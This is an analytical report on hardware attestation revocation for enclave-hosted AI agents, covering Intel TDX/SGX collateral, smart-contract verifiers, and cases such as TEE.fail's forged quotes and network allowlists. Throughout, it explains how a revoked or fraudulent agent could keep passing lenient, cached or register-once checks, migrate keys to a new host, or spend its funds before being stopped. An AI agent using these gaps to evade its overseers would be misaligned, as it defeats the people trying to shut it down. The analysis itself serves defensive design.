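Suppose a server with a fourth-generation Xeon processor has every TDX fix up to August 2025 but lacks the February 2026 update, which fixed five listed flaws and required version 1.5.24 of the TDX module. The server still runs version 1.5.16, and Intel hasn't revoked its certificate. On 10 December 2026, an agent on this server contacts four counterparties.

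The strict one requests "early" collateral and receives the version list from the February 2026 recovery. The processor's version numbers are high enough, but the module's is too low, so the combined status is "OutOfDate". Because the strict one follows Intel's advice to accept only an "OK" result, it rejects the agent.

The default one also accepts only "OK", but it requests collateral without specifying a version. Since August 2026, Intel has answered such requests with the list from the August 2025 recovery. The server meets that list's requirements, so the result is "UpToDate" and the counterparty accepts the agent.

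The cached one uses "early" collateral that its developers downloaded on 1 February 2026 and built into their program. This was the newest version at the time, but it predates the February recovery and expired in early March. The library reports that the machine is up to date but the collateral has expired. The program ignores the expiry warning and accepts the agent.

The last is a social network that checks only a password and never sees a quote. It accepts the agent too.

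Now suppose that Intel had also revoked all of the server's certificates on 1 December. The table gives both sets of verdicts.

| Counterparty | Verdict on the missing update | Verdict if Intel had also revoked the certificates |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | Rejects, because the newest list requires a newer module | Rejects |
| Default | Accepts, because the default list is a recovery behind | Rejects, if its revocation list dates from after 1 December |
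| Cached | Accepts, because its list predates the update | Accepts, because its revocation list is just as old |
| None | Accepts, because it never asks | Accepts |

Only the strict counterparty notices the missing update. Revoking the certificates would probably change the default counterparty's verdict too, because revocation lists have no 12-month delay. Neither the missing update nor revocation affects the other two counterparties.

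The cached counterparty accepts the agent only because its copy is very old. By December, any unexpired "early" copy would include the February recovery, so the counterparty would have rejected the agent. The default counterparty will start rejecting the server when Intel changes the default list on 10 February 2027, unless the host updates the module first.

Even after an update, the strict counterparty may reject the agent until the agent restarts, because the agent's quote still records the module version it started with. Intel's library has a TDX result, "TD_RELAUNCH_ADVISED", that apparently covers this situation.

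## Do smart contracts check revocation?

Most smart contracts check only whether a transaction has a valid signature, so an Intel revocation doesn't affect them. A few also check attestation, usually once, when an agent registers, and then rely on the stored result. For a revocation to change that result, somebody has to post Intel's new revocation list to the blockchain and usually somebody has to pay for the contract to check the agent again.

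### Why a contract can't ask Intel

A smart contract can read only the transaction that calls it and data already on the blockchain, so unlike a strict service, it can't download Intel's newest list before deciding whether to deal with an agent. This restriction exists because many computers run the same contract and must all get the same result, including computers that join the network years later and replay its history. If each one sent its own request to Intel, some might get a different answer.

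Outside data reaches a smart contract when somebody posts it to the blockchain. Blockchain developers call a system that fetches such data an oracle. Allen and colleagues explain that an oracle can show which source the data came from but not that the data is correct. Intel signs its revocation lists, so the contract can check the signature itself and doesn't have to trust whoever posted the list. But a valid signature doesn't show whether Intel has since signed a newer list.

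### Posting Intel's lists

Automata, a project that builds attestation tools for blockchains, keeps Intel's collateral in smart contracts that other contracts can read. According to Automata's *Intel SGX/TDX DCAP*, the tools run on more than 20 networks, and their users include Phala, Secret Network and Oasis. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* (2026), by an employee of Ritual, also names ElizaOS, a framework for building AI agents, as a user.

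In an early version, the contract's owner uploaded the collateral by hand, and the contract did not check Intel's signature on the TCB data. Automata itself called this insecure because anyone who took over the owner's account could compromise every check.

1. Somebody downloads a new list from Intel and sends it to the store in a transaction.

2. The store checks the signature using the issuer's certificate, which it already holds. That certificate must lead back to Intel's root, and the store compares the root's public key with the one it expects from Intel.

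3. The store rejects the list if the list has expired, or if Intel has revoked the certificate of the key that signed it.

4. It also rejects the list if it already holds a newer one.

5. If everything passes, the store saves the list, and every contract that reads from the store starts using it.

The fourth step prevents a host from supplying an older revocation list that hasn't expired yet, which many other verifiers would accept. Once the new list has been posted, nobody can put the old one back, so one person who notices a revocation can enforce it for every contract that uses the store.

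Who may post depends on the version. In version 1.0, anyone could post anything that Intel had signed, and the TCB evaluation number could never go down. The store kept only one version of TCB Info per processor type, so anyone who posted the "early" version on the day of disclosure would have imposed it on every contract on that blockchain, including contracts whose developers wanted the usual 12 months.

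Version 1.1 avoids this by giving each evaluation number its own storage contract, so a relying contract can choose which number to use. But people who want to add TCB Info or a quoting enclave's identity now have to request it through Automata's dashboard. Automata describes no such restriction for the contract that holds revocation lists, so anyone can probably still post a list.

Relying contracts find the right storage contract through a router. According to Automata's *PCCS Router*, the router's owner can point it at different storage contracts and limit who may read from it. After each TCB recovery, the owner presumably has to add an address for the new number before any contract can use it. Contracts that use the router have to trust Automata as well as Intel, because the owner could also cut off a particular contract or redirect all of them to a store that skips the signature checks.

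### If nobody posts

According to Automata's *DCAP Services*, most lists in the store last 30 days, but the root's revocation list lasts a year. When a list expires, the router returns an error, and quotes that depend on the list stop verifying. Judging by its documented errors, the router makes an expired list harder to ignore than Intel's library does. A contract can also always check the time, because each block carries a timestamp.

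If nobody posted for a month, or if Intel stopped signing, contracts would reject honest and revoked agents alike, with no way to distinguish the two causes. Automata offers to automate the posting through its dashboard, but the dashboard doesn't cover older community deployments, so someone else has to post for those.

These date checks have also contained mistakes. OpenZeppelin (2025), a smart contract auditor, examined a modified copy of Automata's router that Jovay, an Ant Digital blockchain, planned to use. The copy already included a fix for a fault in the expiry check, but the auditor found that it could still treat missing collateral as valid if the caller supplied a date of zero. Jovay's developers corrected the mistake.

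### What the verifier returns

Anyone, including the agent, can have a quote checked by sending it to Automata's verification contract. The contract reads the quote's format and passes the quote to the verifier for that format. The verifier fetches the collateral through the router, checks the certificates and signatures, and compares the machine's version numbers with Intel's table. It then returns a success flag and, if the check succeeded, the TCB status, the processor type, the measurements and any security advisories that apply.

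By default, the verifier uses the "standard" collateral, which Automata defines as having the highest evaluation number whose recovery is at least 12 months old. The contract determines this number from Intel's signed list of dates. The year's delay for routine fixes therefore applies on the blockchain too, unless the calling contract requests a specific number.

Automata doesn't list which statuses make the success flag false. The verifier returns a status even when it reports success, so some machines that fall short of "UpToDate" presumably pass. The calling contract has to read the status and apply its own rule. The sample contract in an older copy of Automata's README tests only the success flag and leaves the rest to the developer, so a developer who copied it without adding a rule might accept an outdated machine.

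The extra details would let a carefully written contract reject a whole processor type, or any machine with a particular advisory, even if Intel still accepted the machine.

### The price of asking again

Ethereum measures computation in gas, which the sender of a transaction pays for. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* puts the cost of checking an Intel quote at about 4 to 5 million gas. A plain transfer of ether uses 21,000 gas, so one check costs as much as roughly 200 transfers.

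Most of the work is parsing certificates and checking P-256 signatures. Ethereum had no built-in way to check these signatures until the Fusaka upgrade. The estimate of 4 to 5 million gas matches what Automata reported in 2024, before that upgrade, so the current cost may be lower on networks that have adopted it.

A contract that checked one agent every day, at 4.5 million gas per check, would use about 1.6 billion gas a year. That would cost about 1.6 ether at a gas price of 1 gwei (a billionth of an ether), or about 33 ether at 20 gwei. If the contract checked the quote with every payment, the checks would cost far more than the payments. The agent would normally pay for the checks, but an agent on a revoked machine has no reason to pay for a check that it will fail.

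A zero-knowledge proof makes the check much cheaper. Another computer verifies the quote and produces a short proof that it did so correctly, and the contract checks only the proof. Automata reported in 2024 that checking the proof used 325,000 to 410,000 gas and producing it took up to five minutes. At 351,000 gas, the daily check would cost about 0.13 ether a year at 1 gwei, plus the proving service's charges.

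The proof adds another party to the check. If someone finds a flaw in a version of the proving software, the contract that verifies its proofs can freeze that version. Quotes that arrive with proofs from that version then fail, even if nothing is wrong with the machine.

The direct check uses more gas for AWS Nitro Enclaves, about 63 million. Espresso Systems' *ZK Attestation Verification* reports that Fusaka's changes to gas prices made this check infeasible on the secondary networks built on top of Ethereum, so the company switched to zero-knowledge proofs. Gas usually costs much less on these networks than on Ethereum itself, which makes repeated Intel checks more realistic there.

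### Register once

The cheapest design checks the agent's quote only once. The program inside the enclave creates a key and puts the matching blockchain address in the quote. The contract verifies the quote and saves the address. From then on, it accepts anything signed with that key, because checking a signature costs very little. If Intel revokes the machine a week later, the contract still accepts the key because it doesn't check the quote again.

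After fully checking a machine's quote, Jovay's contracts could save the attestation key that the machine uses to sign quotes. They would then accept later quotes signed with that key after checking the signature and, if the contract's owner had switched this on, the measurements. These later checks skipped Intel's revocation lists and version tables, so a revocation affected a saved key only if the owner, a single account holder, noticed it and deleted the key. OpenZeppelin assumed in its audit that the owner would do this promptly whenever Intel revoked a TCB.

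An owner's action may still have little effect if the contract stores its results in the wrong place. Cantina's *Coinbase*, a security review of a registry for Nitro Enclaves, found that removing an enclave image from the approved list did not affect signers already registered with that image. Those signers would have kept working even if the owner had removed the image because an attacker had compromised it. Coinbase fixed this. Base's *TEE Prover*, documentation for Coinbase's blockchain, now states that a signer "that is no longer registered" cannot pass verification.

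### Register with an expiry date

A contract can also save an expiry date with the address and stop accepting the agent after that date. To continue, the agent has to present a new quote, which the contract checks against the lists in the store at that time.

The contract's developer has to choose an interval of *T* days between checks. The agent pays for 365/*T* checks a year, and a revoked agent can remain trusted for up to *T* days. With *T* = 90 and 4.5 million gas per check, the cost is about 18 million gas a year. A revocation at a random time would then take 45 days on average to have an effect, if somebody posts Intel's new lists before the next check.

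Oasis' *Attestation Is not Enough* argues that a network should set rules, including which hardware is acceptable and how often to require re-attestation. Oasis' network verifies attestations and enforces the rules through consensus, so individual users don't have to interpret attestation quotes.

With expiry, nobody has to watch for revocations, because a revoked agent drops out when it fails to renew. But an honest agent also drops out if it runs out of money for gas, its host is slow to install an update the contract requires, or nobody has posted fresh collateral when it tries to renew.

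### Register with removal

Flashbots, one of the groups behind TEE_HEE, took another approach in Flashtestations, a system for proving on a blockchain that a TDX machine produced a particular output. Its first purpose is to show that the blocks of Unichain, a network developed by Uniswap Labs, come from software that orders transactions fairly. An agent could also use the Flashtestations registry.

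In Flashbots' *Flashtestations*, the program creates a key when it starts and submits a quote containing the key's address to a registry. The registry has Automata's contract verify the quote, then saves the address, the measurements and the full quote. A separate policy contract lists the approved software and accepts a machine only if the registry marks it as valid and its measurements match an entry on the list.

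The registry saves each registered machine's complete quote so that anyone can challenge it later by calling `invalidateAttestation` with the machine's address. The registry then runs the saved quote through the verifier again, using the collateral currently on the blockchain. It marks the machine as invalid only if the quote no longer verifies, and every policy that uses the registry then stops accepting that machine.

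But somebody has to make the call, and the registry goes on treating the machine as valid until they do. OpenZeppelin (2026), which audited the code in August 2025, lists this reliance on outsiders as a trust assumption. The challenger also has to pay for the verification, and neither the audit nor Flashbots' documentation mentions a reward. A competitor or a victim might pay anyway, but perhaps nobody would if the agent were harmless and little known.

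The auditors also found that the registry didn't account for a fee that Automata's contract can charge. If Automata had set one, the registry couldn't have registered or removed machines. The developers fixed this before it caused a problem.

One difficulty with the design is that a stored quote describes the machine as it was on the day the agent registered. If the host later installs an update, the stored quote still contains the old version numbers, and a challenger might be able to remove an agent whose machine is now fine. The agent would have to register again with a new quote after each important update.

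The other difficulty is expired collateral, which the documentation for Automata's router describes as an error that cancels the whole call. If the error reaches the registry, nobody can remove any machine until somebody posts new lists. If the verifier instead turned the error into an ordinary failure, anybody could remove every honest machine on the network while the collateral was expired.

It isn't clear how widely people use the system. In October 2025, Tei's *Beyond Flashtestations* described it as not yet ready for production because some parts, such as the proofs attached to blocks, were unfinished.

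### One revocation, three contracts

Suppose an agent registers on 1 October 2026 with three contracts that use Automata's verifier with its default settings. One registers agents only once, one requires a new quote every 90 days, and one allows removal in the way Flashtestations does. On 1 December, Intel revokes all the PCK certificates of the agent's server, but the revocation list in the store dates from 20 November.

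| Date | Event | Register once | 90-day expiry | Removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 October | The agent registers | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| 1 December | Intel revokes the certificates | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| 4 December | Somebody posts the new revocation list | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| 6 December | Somebody challenges the agent's quote | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects |
| 30 December | The 90 days end, and the agent can't renew | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |

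If nobody had posted the new list, the old one would have expired on 20 December. The agent would still have failed to renew on 30 December, either because the store had no current list or because the current list included its server. But the removal contract might have kept the agent while the store had no valid list.

An agent that gets its keys from a KMS could move to another server and register again, probably within a day. An agent whose keys can't leave the revoked server couldn't do this, although the first contract would still accept it.

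A TCB recovery takes much longer to have any effect. Suppose Intel revokes nothing, but the server lacks the fixes from the recovery of 10 February 2026. The default collateral doesn't include that recovery until 10 February 2027, so under the second contract the agent can renew on 30 December 2026 and is safe until 30 March 2027. The contract would then reject the next renewal, more than 13 months after Intel disclosed the flaws, but only if its developer had chosen to reject "OutOfDate". Under the third contract, someone could challenge the agent from 10 February 2027, but the challenge would succeed only if Automata's verifier counts "OutOfDate" as a failure.

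### What agent platforms do

On dstack, the main check happens outside the blockchain, when the KMS decides whether to release the agent's keys. The application's contract mainly lists approved configurations, so it plays little part in a revocation unless its developer has upgraded it to the newer rule requiring "UpToDate".

The owner of the application's contract controls the list of approved configurations. The owner may be one developer, a group that must sign jointly, or a contract that carries out the result of a vote. A developer who wants to prove that nobody can change the agent may give up this control. If the developer did so before the new rule existed, the contract can never adopt it, though the KMS may still refuse the machine independently.

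NEAR's Shade Agents give a contract much more control. NEAR is a blockchain with a network of nodes that jointly hold signing keys, so no single node has a complete key. A Shade Agent registers with a contract by submitting its attestation, and the contract's owner decides which code to approve. To move money on another blockchain, the agent sends a request to the contract, which then requests a signature from the nodes, so the agent never has the key to that money.

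If the contract stopped recognising an agent, the agent would lose access to those funds at once, and another registered copy could take over. Revocation by Intel would have this effect only if the contract checked the agent's attestation again. Otherwise, an agent that registered before the revocation could keep requesting signatures.

ERC-8004, a proposed Ethereum standard for finding agents and deciding whether to trust them, lets validators decide whether to check revocation. A validator examines an agent and posts a score from 0 to 100 in a shared registry. The examination might include verifying an enclave's quote, but the standard doesn't specify how to verify one or how often. The score remains until the validator posts another, so a score based on a quote from before a revocation could mislead people who read it afterwards.

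In each of these systems, the power to change what a contract accepts belongs to somebody other than Intel.

| System | What the contract relies on | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Automata, version 1.0 | Intel's signed lists | Anyone who posts a newer one |
| Automata, version 1.1 | Storage contracts chosen by the router | The router's owner |
| Flashtestations registry | Machines with valid quotes | Anyone, if a quote passes or fails; the owner can replace the code |
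| Flashtestations policy | Approved software | The policy's owner or governing body |
| Jovay | Approved measurements and saved keys | A single owner |
| dstack application | Approved configurations | The contract's owner, unless they have given this up |
| Shade Agents | Approved code | The contract's owner |
| ERC-8004 | A validator's score | That validator |

### An agent's money

An agent on a revoked server may fail all these checks and still spend everything in its wallet, because an ordinary token transfer requires only a valid signature and enough funds. An exchange contract also sets conditions on price but doesn't normally require an attestation quote either, so the agent can swap its tokens for another currency and pay a new host. Allen and colleagues list irreversibility among the characteristic features of cryptocurrencies, and a revocation doesn't undo payments the agent has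 already made.

A developer could write a vault that pays out only to agents with a current registration. Revocation could then freeze the money, but only if the registration expired or somebody challenged it. The developer would also have to decide who gets the frozen money. Otherwise, the vault could lock up an honest agent's savings because the agent's host was late with an update.

Some issuers can also freeze their tokens directly. The issuer of USDC, a token that tracks the dollar, can block any address. It doesn't need to know whether the address belongs to an agent or what hardware the agent runs on, and it can act whether or not Intel still trusts that hardware.

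### Contracts that can change and contracts that can't

The owner of a contract with replaceable code has a similar power within that contract. OpenZeppelin's audit of Flashtestations describes upgrades as the registry's only permissioned action and "a central point of control". The owner could install a version that removed one agent by its address, for any reason, on the same day, or one that ignored Intel's lists and kept a revoked agent registered. For an agent whose income depends on such a contract, the owner probably matters more than Intel.

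If nobody can change the contract, nobody has this power, but the contract keeps its original rule even after the rule stops working. For example, a developer might have fixed the contract's evaluation number at 19, the "early" version in the summer of 2025. Intel stopped supplying collateral with that number on 12 August 2026, when 20 became the default, and the last copies expired by about 10 September. From then on, the contract would have rejected every new quote, even those from fully patched machines. If it also registered agents once and had no way to remove them, it would still accept every agent already on its list, including any whose machine Intel had since revoked.

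## What happened when Intel revoked keys and closed services?

Since 2022 Intel has postponed the enforcement of security fixes, closed an attestation service, revoked a key that researchers had extracted, and announced the end of SGX. As far as the public record shows, it took none of these steps in response to an enclave agent's actions. The cases still show how long Intel waits, who else has to act before a change takes effect, and what stops working. The most abrupt disruption came from two blockchain networks, Secret Network and Phala, which shut out machines that Intel still certified.

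### Fixes that Intel put off enforcing

In 2022 many verifiers still relied on Intel's older attestation service, which let Intel start enforcing a security update for every user on the same day. The service used Enhanced Privacy ID (EPID), a signature scheme in which a processor proves that it belongs to a group of genuine Intel processors without revealing which one it is.

Intel planned to start enforcing its first updates of 2022 on 19 July, after a trial from 21 June in the environment where developers tested their software. After 19 July, a machine without the new microcode and software would no longer have received a good attestation result. Intel then withdrew both dates, citing feedback from partners and "functional sightings", meaning malfunctions, on some of the affected products, though it said the fixes still worked against the flaws. It now aimed to start enforcement by 18 April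 2023, nine months later than first planned.

If Intel had kept to its July date, some owners might have had to choose between a machine that failed attestation and an update that made it malfunction. The delay spared them that choice. It would also have let any AI agent in an enclave on an unpatched machine keep passing attestation for longer, and it gave attackers who had read about the flaws the same extra months to exploit them.

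Relying parties could act before Intel did. After the SGX.fail warning, all of Secret Network's active nodes had upgraded by 2 November 2022. Two days later, Intel updated its notice with a link to plans for a TCB recovery in the last quarter of the year, so the network had probably finished upgrading before Intel began to enforce anything.

The next large flaw, Downfall, became public on 8 August 2023, after an embargo of almost a year. Daniel Moghimi, a Google researcher, had found that malicious software could use it to steal data from other programs on the same processor, including the sealing keys of enclaves. It affected many of the Xeon processors in cloud servers. This time, a new option let verifiers get the new version list on the day of the announcement by requesting "early" collateral. Users of the EPID service had to wait until Intel enforced the fix for everyone later that year.

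The option had a fault at first. Intel's server returned either the new list or the old one, depending on whether any letters in the processor type's code were capitalized. A verifier that used the wrong form would have kept accepting vulnerable machines, because the old list had a valid Intel signature. Developers who were following the recovery noticed the discrepancy. Nobody was keeping an independent record of the lists Intel published, so a verifier that had received the old one could not easily have discovered the error.

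There is no count of how many verifiers used the "early" option for Downfall, and no report of a network that stopped because of it.

### A service that closed on time

Intel's *End of Life Announcement* gave 2 April 2025 as the closing date for every version of the EPID service. Intel had limited access to the test environment about six months earlier, on 29 September 2024. It promised developers reminders and suggested they move to either its Trust Authority service or the newer system in which verifiers check quotes themselves.

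Intel closed the service on the planned date. It explained that many of the processors that used the service were no longer serviced, while more recent ones worked only with the newer system. People who still ran old hardware, or old software on hardware that supported both systems, therefore had to move to the newer one. Some probably had to replace their machines as well as their code, because the earliest SGX processors can't use the newer system.

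An enclave agent still running on one of those early processors on 3 April would have carried on, and after a restart it could still have read any data it had sealed. But it could not have convinced anyone new that it was running in an enclave, because only Intel had checked EPID quotes and Intel had stopped. Unlike a revoked agent, it could not have looked for a more lenient verifier.

No network or application seems to have announced that it halted. Secret Network and Phala both still used SGX machines in September 2025, after the closure. This is weak evidence about other projects. Large networks had the staff to migrate and users who would notice a failure, but a small project that lost its attestation might have shut down without telling anyone.

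### A closing date that moved twice

Intel planned to close versions 2 and 3 of its Provisioning Certification Service, which supplies its attestation collateral, by 31 October 2025 and told customers to move to version 4. The old versions were already returning a warning about the change.

Intel extended the deadline by six months, to 30 April 2026 (Scott_R_Intel, *Intel PCS API versions 2 and 3*). It then moved the closure to 13 May, with work due to start at around 11 p.m. Pacific time (Scott_R_Intel, *Intel® SGX PCS API versions 2 and 3*). Intel didn't explain the second delay, but TCB recovery 19 became the default on the same day, so Intel may have wanted to make both changes at once.

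The old versions supplied the same kind of signed data as the new one, and closing them didn't change any machine's status. The closure threatened verifiers whose developers hadn't updated them. If such a verifier had fetched fresh collateral on the last day, and that copy lasted the usual 30 days, it could have kept working until about 12 June. After that, it would have rejected every machine, including fully patched servers running honest agents, unless its developers had set it to ignore expiry. Neither the agents nor their hosts could have repaired the verifier.

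There seem to be no public reports of failures after 13 May. Intel could presumably see from its logs how many customers still called the old versions, and it may have waited until few did. If so, the lack of reported damage is weak evidence that closing a collateral service is harmless, because few customers still depended on the old versions.

### Two attacks that no update could fix

In autumn 2025, researchers showed twice that someone with physical access to a server could extract its attestation keys and use them to forge quotes. WireTap, published on 30 September, worked against SGX on third-generation Xeon processors. TEE.fail, published on 28 October, extended the attack to later Xeon generations and to TDX, which most enclave agents on Intel hardware use.

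WireTap tested Secret Network, Phala and two other networks, Crust and IntegriTEE. On Secret Network's test network, its fake enclave passed as a real one and received the consensus seed, the secret that SGX.fail had extracted by other means three years earlier. TEE.fail produced a TDX quote with nonsense measurements, and standard verification still gave it Intel's best status, "UpToDate".

In its announcement about *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel kept to its earlier position that physical attacks of this type were out of scope, meaning it had never promised that its processors would withstand them. AMD took the same view of its own processors and planned no firmware update. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* points out that microcode can't repair the memory encryption, so the weakness will last as long as the hardware does.

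Intel's usual remedy, a TCB recovery, was ruled out because it relies on owners installing an update, and there was none. Intel could still have marked every vulnerable type as out of date, but that would have covered every TDX server on the market. Most of these were in data centres where an attacker was unlikely to reach them, and their owners could have done nothing to restore their status. Intel did not change the statuses. It could still revoke individual keys if it knew which ones had leaked.

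### The bot with a genuine key

Intel soon had a key to revoke. The TEE.fail researchers built a bot that produced fake attestations, called quotes, and signed them with a genuine SGX attestation key. Outsiders could use the bot to see that a valid signature no longer proved an attestation was genuine. The bot also gave Intel sample quotes, and a quote normally carries the certificate of the machine that signed it.

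Intel updated its revocation lists and asked everyone running a verifier to check that their copy was from after 2 p.m. Pacific time on 9 November 2025, 12 days after the attack became public. With the new list, a verifier should have rejected any SGX or TDX quote from the bot. The bot could still sign quotes, and Intel acknowledged that the researchers' sample verifier, which used a stored list, would still accept them.

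Other verifiers that had stored a list just before the change could have accepted the bot's quotes until about 9 December. Nobody has published figures on how many verifiers refreshed their lists when Intel asked.

Intel published the new list through versions 2, 3 and 4 of its certification service. Verifiers that still relied on versions 2 and 3 could fetch it only because Intel had delayed closing those versions. Under the original timetable, both would have closed on 31 October, nine days before the revocation.

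The case partly answers Elod's question on Intel's forum about stolen keys, since Intel revoked the key in 12 days without a TCB recovery. But the researchers wanted people to see what they had done. If a thief used a stolen key quietly, Intel would not know which key to add to the revocation list. Intel asks anyone who suspects that a genuine key "is being used maliciously" to tell its product security team, so it relies at least partly on outsiders to notice.

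Intel has yet to show publicly how it would handle the most awkward situation, a key stolen from a server with honest tenants. In this case, the revoked key presumably came from a machine that the researchers controlled, and there is no report that anyone else's enclave was running on it.

A leak can also affect too many processors for a chip maker to revoke keys one at a time. In April 2026, Intel (2026) responded to a researcher who claimed to have found a key that decrypts the individual SGX keys of Gemini Lake and Gemini Lake Refresh processors. If the claim is right, anyone with that key is a step closer to the secrets of every machine with these processors, and Intel would have to stop trusting all of them. Some of these products had already left baseline servicing. TDX was not affected, so the claim posed little threat to agents on current servers.

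### Networks that made their own lists

Revoking the bot's key did not affect any keys that other people might have extracted and kept secret, so a network that admitted any machine with a valid quote was still vulnerable to the attack. The WireTap paper recommended that networks stop letting arbitrary parties join as trusted nodes, and several networks did so without waiting for Intel.

Secret Network responded to the WireTap attack before it became public. According to Secret Network, its 1.22 upgrade stopped new nodes from joining and set up an allowlist of known machines, including those of its validators. The upgrade also replaced the consensus seed, in case someone else had found the attack first. For the next version, the developers planned to admit new nodes by governance vote. Machines on Microsoft's Azure cloud would not need a vote, because Azure signs a statement that a machine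 is in one of its data centres.

So a machine could have a valid Intel certificate, every update and the status "UpToDate", and still fail to get in, because Intel's assessment of the hardware had become one of several conditions for admission.

Secret Network's developers also considered blocking the attack themselves by hardening Intel's quoting enclave and the enclave that holds the PCK. They called this complex and high-risk, and they would probably have needed Intel to sign the modified enclaves.

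Phala (2025) went further on the day of the disclosure, announcing that its network would admit no new SGX workers (the machines that run its customers' programs) and was shutting down the existing ones. This is the clearest case in the record of running enclaves being taken out of service because of a flaw, and the decision was Phala's, since Intel had revoked none of those machines. The effect was probably small because Phala described its use of SGX as minimal. Its cloud service and dstack didn't use SGX and kept running.

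Phala told the operators of the closed machines to prepare for TDX and NVIDIA's confidential computing, and described TDX as "hardened against physical bus-level attacks". TEE.fail disproved that claim four weeks later. AMD's processors had the same limitation, so by then the operators had no obvious technology to switch to.

After TEE.fail, Secret Network told its users and node operators that they didn't need to do anything because the earlier measures also covered the new attack. It called physical access "essentially impossible" in its cloud environments, which is too confident. *Physical integrity* acknowledges the protection that guards and biometric checks give data centres, but warns that an insider with brief access could carry out the attack quickly and cheaply.

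Secret Network, Phala, NEAR, Oasis and Nillion also started Proof of Cloud, an alliance whose members confirm that one another's servers are in a professional data centre. *Physical integrity* reports that in 2026 only the alliance's first level was working, in which people inspect each machine and vouch for who controls it. This is hard to do for thousands of machines. The alliance also had no public register that software could query, so a smart contract couldn't use the results.

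BuilderNet, a network that includes Flashbots, and Unichain had less to change because they already restricted who could participate, partly by network address. ElizaOS, the framework for AI agents, was more exposed because it relied on Automata's verifier, which the TEE.fail researchers had fooled with a forged quote on a test network. Some projects that use Automata add their own checks, such as a list of approved software or network addresses, but a project that relied on the quote alone had no defence against a forged one.

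*Physical integrity* sums up the responses as "Everyone moved to permissioned. Or was already there." "Permissioned" here means that somebody has to approve a machine before it can join. Ritual, the author's employer, is building a TEE network and has to solve the same problem. The conclusion covers only networks that published a response, and the others may not have changed anything.

An allowlist can be a worse obstacle for an enclave agent than a revocation. A revoked agent with its keys in a KMS can move to another rented server and start again. On a network with an allowlist, the new server also needs approval, and an agent that picks its hosts from strangers on an open market may not find an approved one. The network can also delete a server from its list without asking Intel or waiting for verifiers to download anything.

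Intel may give the companies that run servers a similar role. It has published a specification called Platform Ownership Endorsement, which lets an operator sign a statement that it controls a particular machine. If the owner resets the machine's SGX identity, the identifier in that statement changes, and the old endorsement would be useless to someone who had stolen the old keys. The tools for it had not shipped when *Physical integrity* came out. If relying parties come to require these endorsements, an agent will need signatures from both its host's operator and the chip maker, and either could withhold its signature.

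### The end of SGX

Intel announced on 9 October 2026 that it would phase out SGX, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*. Diamond Rapids, a server processor not yet released, will be the last Xeon to support SGX. Intel will support existing SGX platforms into the early 2030s and concentrate on TDX.

In *Конец эпохи SGX*, a Russian security news site's article on Intel's statement, Antipov (2026) attributes the decision mainly to the work SGX requires of developers. They have to decide which parts of a program need protection and rewrite them to fit inside an enclave. TDX doesn't require this work and is already available on Azure, Google Cloud, IBM Cloud and Alibaba Cloud. Intel has published guidance for moving from SGX to TDX and confidential containers. Antipov adds that organisations that use SGX to verify one specific component will have to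 rethink their design.

Machines with SGX kept working and kept their certificates after 9 October, and Intel is still issuing security updates for them. Each product will reach its firm limit later, at the first TCB recovery after Intel stops servicing it.

The long notice gives ordinary companies years to rewrite their software, but nobody can rewrite an SGX agent whose makers locked themselves out. If the agent sealed its keys to its exact code on one processor, no TDX version can read them. The agent can keep running while the hardware lasts, but it will eventually fail every new attestation check, on a schedule its makers could not have known at launch.

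Most enclave agents on Intel hardware use TDX, but they still depend on SGX because an SGX enclave signs today's TDX quotes. Intel will presumably need another way to sign quotes on the processors that follow Diamond Rapids, and verifiers will need updates to recognise it. An immutable smart contract that accepts only today's format would reject an agent on the newer processors. Flashbots' method of sealing data for TDX virtual machines also needs an SGX enclave on the same processor, so an agent that uses it would have to stay on older hardware or switch to another method.

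### Who got time, and who had to act

The table compares the dates Intel first set with what followed.

| What Intel did | First date | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Enforce the first fixes of 2022 | 19 July 2022 | Postponed, with a goal of 18 April 2023 at the latest |
| Close the EPID service | 2 April 2025 | Closed that day |
| Close versions 2 and 3 of the certification service | 31 October 2025 | Postponed twice, to 13 May 2026 |
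| Revoke the bot's key | None announced beforehand | New list by 9 November 2025, 12 days after disclosure |
| End SGX | Announced 9 October 2026 | Support continues into the early 2030s |

Intel moved slowly when a change would have broken something that paying customers still used, and it said in its 2022 notice that partners' feedback played a part. It moved quickly against the bot, whose loss harmed no customer. The 12 days are therefore a better guide than Intel's long notice periods to how fast it could act against one machine, but they come from a single case in which the researchers had made the problem public and supplied the evidence.

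Of these changes, only the EPID closure took full effect without help from other parties, because Intel itself verified the attestations. By closing the service, Intel gave up its most direct way to enforce a decision on everyone the same day. It kept a similar power only over customers who choose Trust Authority.

None of the cases involved an agent's conduct. The bot comes closest, because Intel revoked its key over what the program was doing, but it was forging attestations, which undermined the service Intel sells. The entries zkSecurity had found on Intel's list a few months earlier also gave a compromised key as the reason. Enclave agents have existed for only about two years, and there is no public sign that anyone has asked Intel to revoke one for fraud or spam, so Intel may never have had to decide whether to do so. A request to revoke an agent that committed fraud from inside a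 genuine enclave would be a new kind of request for Intel, because every quote the agent signed would be true.

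## Can a vendor stop one agent without stopping others?

If somebody asked Intel to revoke one fraudulent agent, Intel would have no list to enter it in. API notes by Hoyer, a software developer, describe what Intel signs for verifiers. The revocation lists contain certificates for machines, and TCB Info contains version numbers for a type of processor. The enclave identities describe only four programs, all Intel's own: the two quoting enclaves and two that help to check quotes. An agent's quote contains its measurements, but Intel publishes nothing to compare them with.

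NVIDIA knows even less about the program. A GPU's report covers its firmware and driver, so NVIDIA couldn't recognise an agent's code even if it saw every report.

Google's documentation for its attestation service, using standard terminology, calls Intel, AMD and NVIDIA "endorsers", which vouch for hardware. A separate "reference value provider" supplies the expected software measurements, and the owners of the verifier and the relying party set the rules. Early SGX processors were an exception to this division because Intel kept a list of applications that could start. Intel could create a similar list today, but every verifier would have to adopt it.

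For now, the narrowest thing Intel can revoke is one machine's certificate. Anyone who wants to stop an agent this way has to find out which machine it is running on.

### Finding the machine

The agent's own quotes usually show which machine it runs on, because a quote normally carries the PCK certificate of the machine that signed it. Judging by *sgx 0.6.1*, a software library that reads these certificates, each certificate contains a Platform Provisioning ID (PPID), the TCB versions and a code for the processor type. On multi-socket platforms, it can also contain a platform instance ID (PIID).

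Many security updates require a new PCK certificate for the machine, but Intel states that the PPID doesn't depend on the TCB. Intel could therefore read the PPID from a single quote, look up the certificates it has issued for that machine and revoke them all.

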